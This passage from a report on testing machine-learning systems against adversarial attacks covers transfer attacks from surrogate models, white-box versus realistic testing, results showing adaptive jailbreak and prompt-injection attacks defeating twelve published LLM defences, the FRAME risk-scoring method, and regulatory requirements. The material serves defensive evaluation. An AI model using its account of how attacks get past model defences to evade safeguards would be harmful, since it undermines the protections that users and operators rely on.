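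Laboratory studies commonly use attacks from a public base model and from surrogates of varying similarity, and the medical and speech experiments used both. Requiring them in a product's release test is an inference from those experiments, as is the order of the six steps. Recording where a model came from is established practice for a different reason. Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures to confirm that a pretrained model is authentic, mainly because some public model files contain malicious code. Testers could use the same record to identify which public base to attack from.

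Few makers have the resources to run every attack at every step. Harguess and Ward (2023), in *Securing the attack surface of AI-enabled systems*, propose using threat modelling, a structured analysis of who might attack a system and how, to identify the likely attacks in the setting where people will use the system. Testers would then start with digital alterations for a filter that accepts uploaded pictures, and with patterns that still work when printed and seen from a distance for a reconnaissance camera.

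### Whether to assume that the attacker knows the design

A white-box test gives the attacker knowledge that the maker may be trying hard to protect. Most security researchers accept this, but some people who assess deployed systems think such tests exaggerate the danger.

The case for assuming that attackers know a system's design goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret. A leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies similar reasoning to learned models. It criticises one defence for being tested mainly against attackers who were unaware of it, since such attackers are not hard to stop. It also warns that if an attack designed for a defence does little better than one that ignores the defence, the designed attack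 is probably a poor one. According to NIST, the paper's attacks defeated 13 published defences.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same approach for Google's Gemini models. It reports testing them with attacks that take the deployed defences into account, to avoid relying on security through obscurity.

#### Twelve defences that failed

The best recent evidence for this side comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, adapted their attacks to each defence and ran them with large computing budgets. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly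 reported rates near zero.

The original rates were low because many developers had reused a fixed collection of known attacks, and others had run general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence. Against two defences that use wording or formatting to keep a model focused on its user's task, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

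People did better than the automated methods in some tests. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The researchers conclude that evaluations of language models should include human attackers. But for image classifiers, simple programs have generally found attacks more reliably than people.

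These results don't measure transfer, because the attackers could work directly on the defended system and adjust their attempts to its responses. Someone who prepares an attack on a surrogate may get no feedback from the target. Nasr and colleagues also set out to learn whether a defence can fail, not how much effort it takes to defeat it, so their rates are best read as stress-test results. They do show that a product can block every attack in a fixed set and still be easy to attack, so replaying known transferred attacks can't establish that a product is robust.

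#### Obstacles that attackers face in practice

The opposing case is that real attackers rarely have a model's weights and often have easier options. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, says that existing research studies attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and that these are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with traditional protections. Smith and Ingram also say that academic attacks may fail in real situations. They think breaking into the surrounding software is often more practical, if the attacker can reach it. After running experiments, RAND researchers came to a similar view of attempts to hide objects from reconnaissance systems.

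Some evidence suggests that real attackers prefer simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation, possibly because the simple methods work. However, the sample would not have included attacks that made the detector confidently wrong, so the study can't show how rare more sophisticated attacks are.

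Transfer weakens the argument that restricted access makes attacks impractical. Later in the same chapter, the National Academies acknowledge that even attacks requiring full access may succeed, because an attacker can prepare them on a more accessible model. They make identifying and mitigating such attacks a research priority for Air Force testing. The finding about impractical attacks is therefore a good guide to how often attackers will obtain the target's weights, but it doesn't reliably show whether they can succeed without them.

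Secrecy can still be useful. NIST says that limiting public information and the number of queries may make attacks on language models harder. The benefit varies a great deal, as the results for separate training data show, and it also depends on where the model runs. A company can guard a model on its own server, but a carmaker sells a copy of its sign detector with every car, and a determined attacker can buy a car and take it apart.

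The two sides partly address different questions. A white-box result shows how badly the component can fail, which the designers of the surrounding system need to know. Results from realistic surrogates are better evidence of how likely a particular attacker is to cause that failure today. A maker who reports only the lower surrogate figure is relying on attackers not to improve their surrogates. Reporting only the higher white-box figure may lead the maker to spend money on an unlikely attack and neglect an easier one.

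### Scoring the risk with FRAME

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks attacks by combining the obstacles an attacker would realistically face with published success rates. It is for people who know their own system but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. It treats transferred attacks as a separate category, in which the attacker uses a surrogate model trained on similar data.

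To use FRAME, the system's owner chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about how far each condition for an attack holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. FRAME multiplies the answers relevant to an attack, so a single missing condition can rule it out. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results to between 0 and 1 to get the attack's feasibility.

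For each way of carrying out the attack, digital or physical, FRAME calculates

likelihood = feasibility × success rate

The success rate comes from a database of published experiments on similar systems. If no experiment matches exactly, FRAME uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. It then combines the two likelihoods and multiplies the result by the severity of the harm:

score = 10 × [1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)] × impact

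The score can't exceed 10. Suppose an attack has a digital likelihood of 0.4, a physical likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.7. The combined likelihood is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, and the score is 3.2.

One example is a system that ranks customer reviews on a shopping site. FRAME gave a score of 5.984 to an attack in which someone repeatedly submits reviews and watches where they appear. It gave 5.593 to a transferred attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate on existing reviews and uses it to write reviews that the site will rank highly. These were the two highest scores, but a figure in the paper assigns them to different attacks than the text does.

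#### What the validation measured

Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six working systems, including an email malware detector and a controller for satellite beams. The developers and researchers who had completed each questionnaire said whether they agreed that the five highest-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three experts then discussed the results together and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

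Neither evaluation included running the attacks. The experts also saw FRAME's results before giving their ratings, which may have influenced them. The validation therefore shows that the rankings seemed reasonable to knowledgeable people, but it doesn't show whether they predict which attacks will succeed. A more demanding test would have experts rank the attacks without seeing FRAME's scores, then compare their ranking and FRAME's with the results of real attempts.

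The published success rates are another source of error. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Correctly extracted rates can still mislead, as the published rates for the sticker attacks did when researchers tried the attacks on production cars.

Some of FRAME's arithmetic also needs correcting. According to the text, the impact score should rise with the severity of the harm, but the printed formula multiplies terms of the form 1 − severity, which would make it fall. FRAME also adjusts for adversarial training by multiplying the old score by the attack's success rate after the training. Since the old score already includes a success rate, an attack that works 50% of the time both before and after training would have its score halved, even though the training made no difference. Multiplying the old score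 by the ratio of the new success rate to the old one would avoid this for purely digital or purely physical attacks.

FRAME could still help a team decide which attacks to test first, especially if nobody on the team specialises in the subject. As described, though, the rescaling gives the most feasible attack on any system a feasibility of 1, even if the system is well protected. The scores are therefore better suited to ranking attacks on one system than to comparing systems, and a low score can't replace a test.

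### What official texts require

Besides NIST's taxonomy and the National Academies' report, official documents that deal with testing learned components include Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI and safety in road vehicles. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme called SABER for testing the security of military AI.

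| Text or programme | Does it mention transfer? | Does it cover testing of the specific system? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, for both predictive and generative models | Advises adaptive tests and repeated evaluation, without a set procedure |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Requires measures suited to the system's circumstances and risks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its published scope | Concerns safety-related behaviour of the whole vehicle |
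| National Academies | Yes, as a research priority | Covers the component, the integrated system and its deployment |
| DARPA's SABER | Not as a separate aim | Aims to test complete military systems under operational conditions |

NIST's taxonomy gives the fullest account of transfer, but it is guidance and doesn't set a pass mark. NIST deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use a system given the possible attacks. It also cautions that adversarial testing can't provide a guarantee, and advises organisations using models in high-stakes settings to consider other measures too.

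The National Academies recommend having a well-resourced red team, a group that acts as the attacker, test the component while it is still separate from the rest of the system. Once the component is part of a larger system, testers should also examine its sensors, data streams and connections. For hidden weaknesses that an attacker has planted in the training data, they suggest making the model fail on purpose to check that a monitoring system notices.

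The report also quotes a January 2023 US Defense Department directive. Under it, the department's test office evaluates whether autonomous weapons have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Such action could include a transferred attack, but the quoted passage doesn't specify which attacks to try. SABER is meant to help fill that gap by building a red team that can assess AI-enabled systems as forces would use them.

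ISO/PAS 8800 is more about safety than security. Its published scope covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of AI components, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity. A sticker on a road sign fits neither standard neatly, because it causes a recognition error without anyone breaking into the car's electronics. A carmaker should therefore decide which team is responsible for testing for such attacks.

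Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the five that will bind makers across many industries. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Makers must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples. Because the article refers to third parties, it is not entirely clear whether it covers an authorised user, such as a clinic that alters its own scans.

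These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed key parts of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, toys and lifts (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*).

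Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to inform the standards and measurement methods that will fill in the details. Until those exist, makers must judge for themselves what is appropriate.

The wording still gives a maker reason to test for transfer. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that technical solutions should fit the system's risks and context. If a product started from a public model, anyone can prepare attacks on that model, and the maker would struggle to argue that this is outside the product's context. Article 15 also requires consistent robustness throughout a system's life, and a single test before the first sale is unlikely to demonstrate that.
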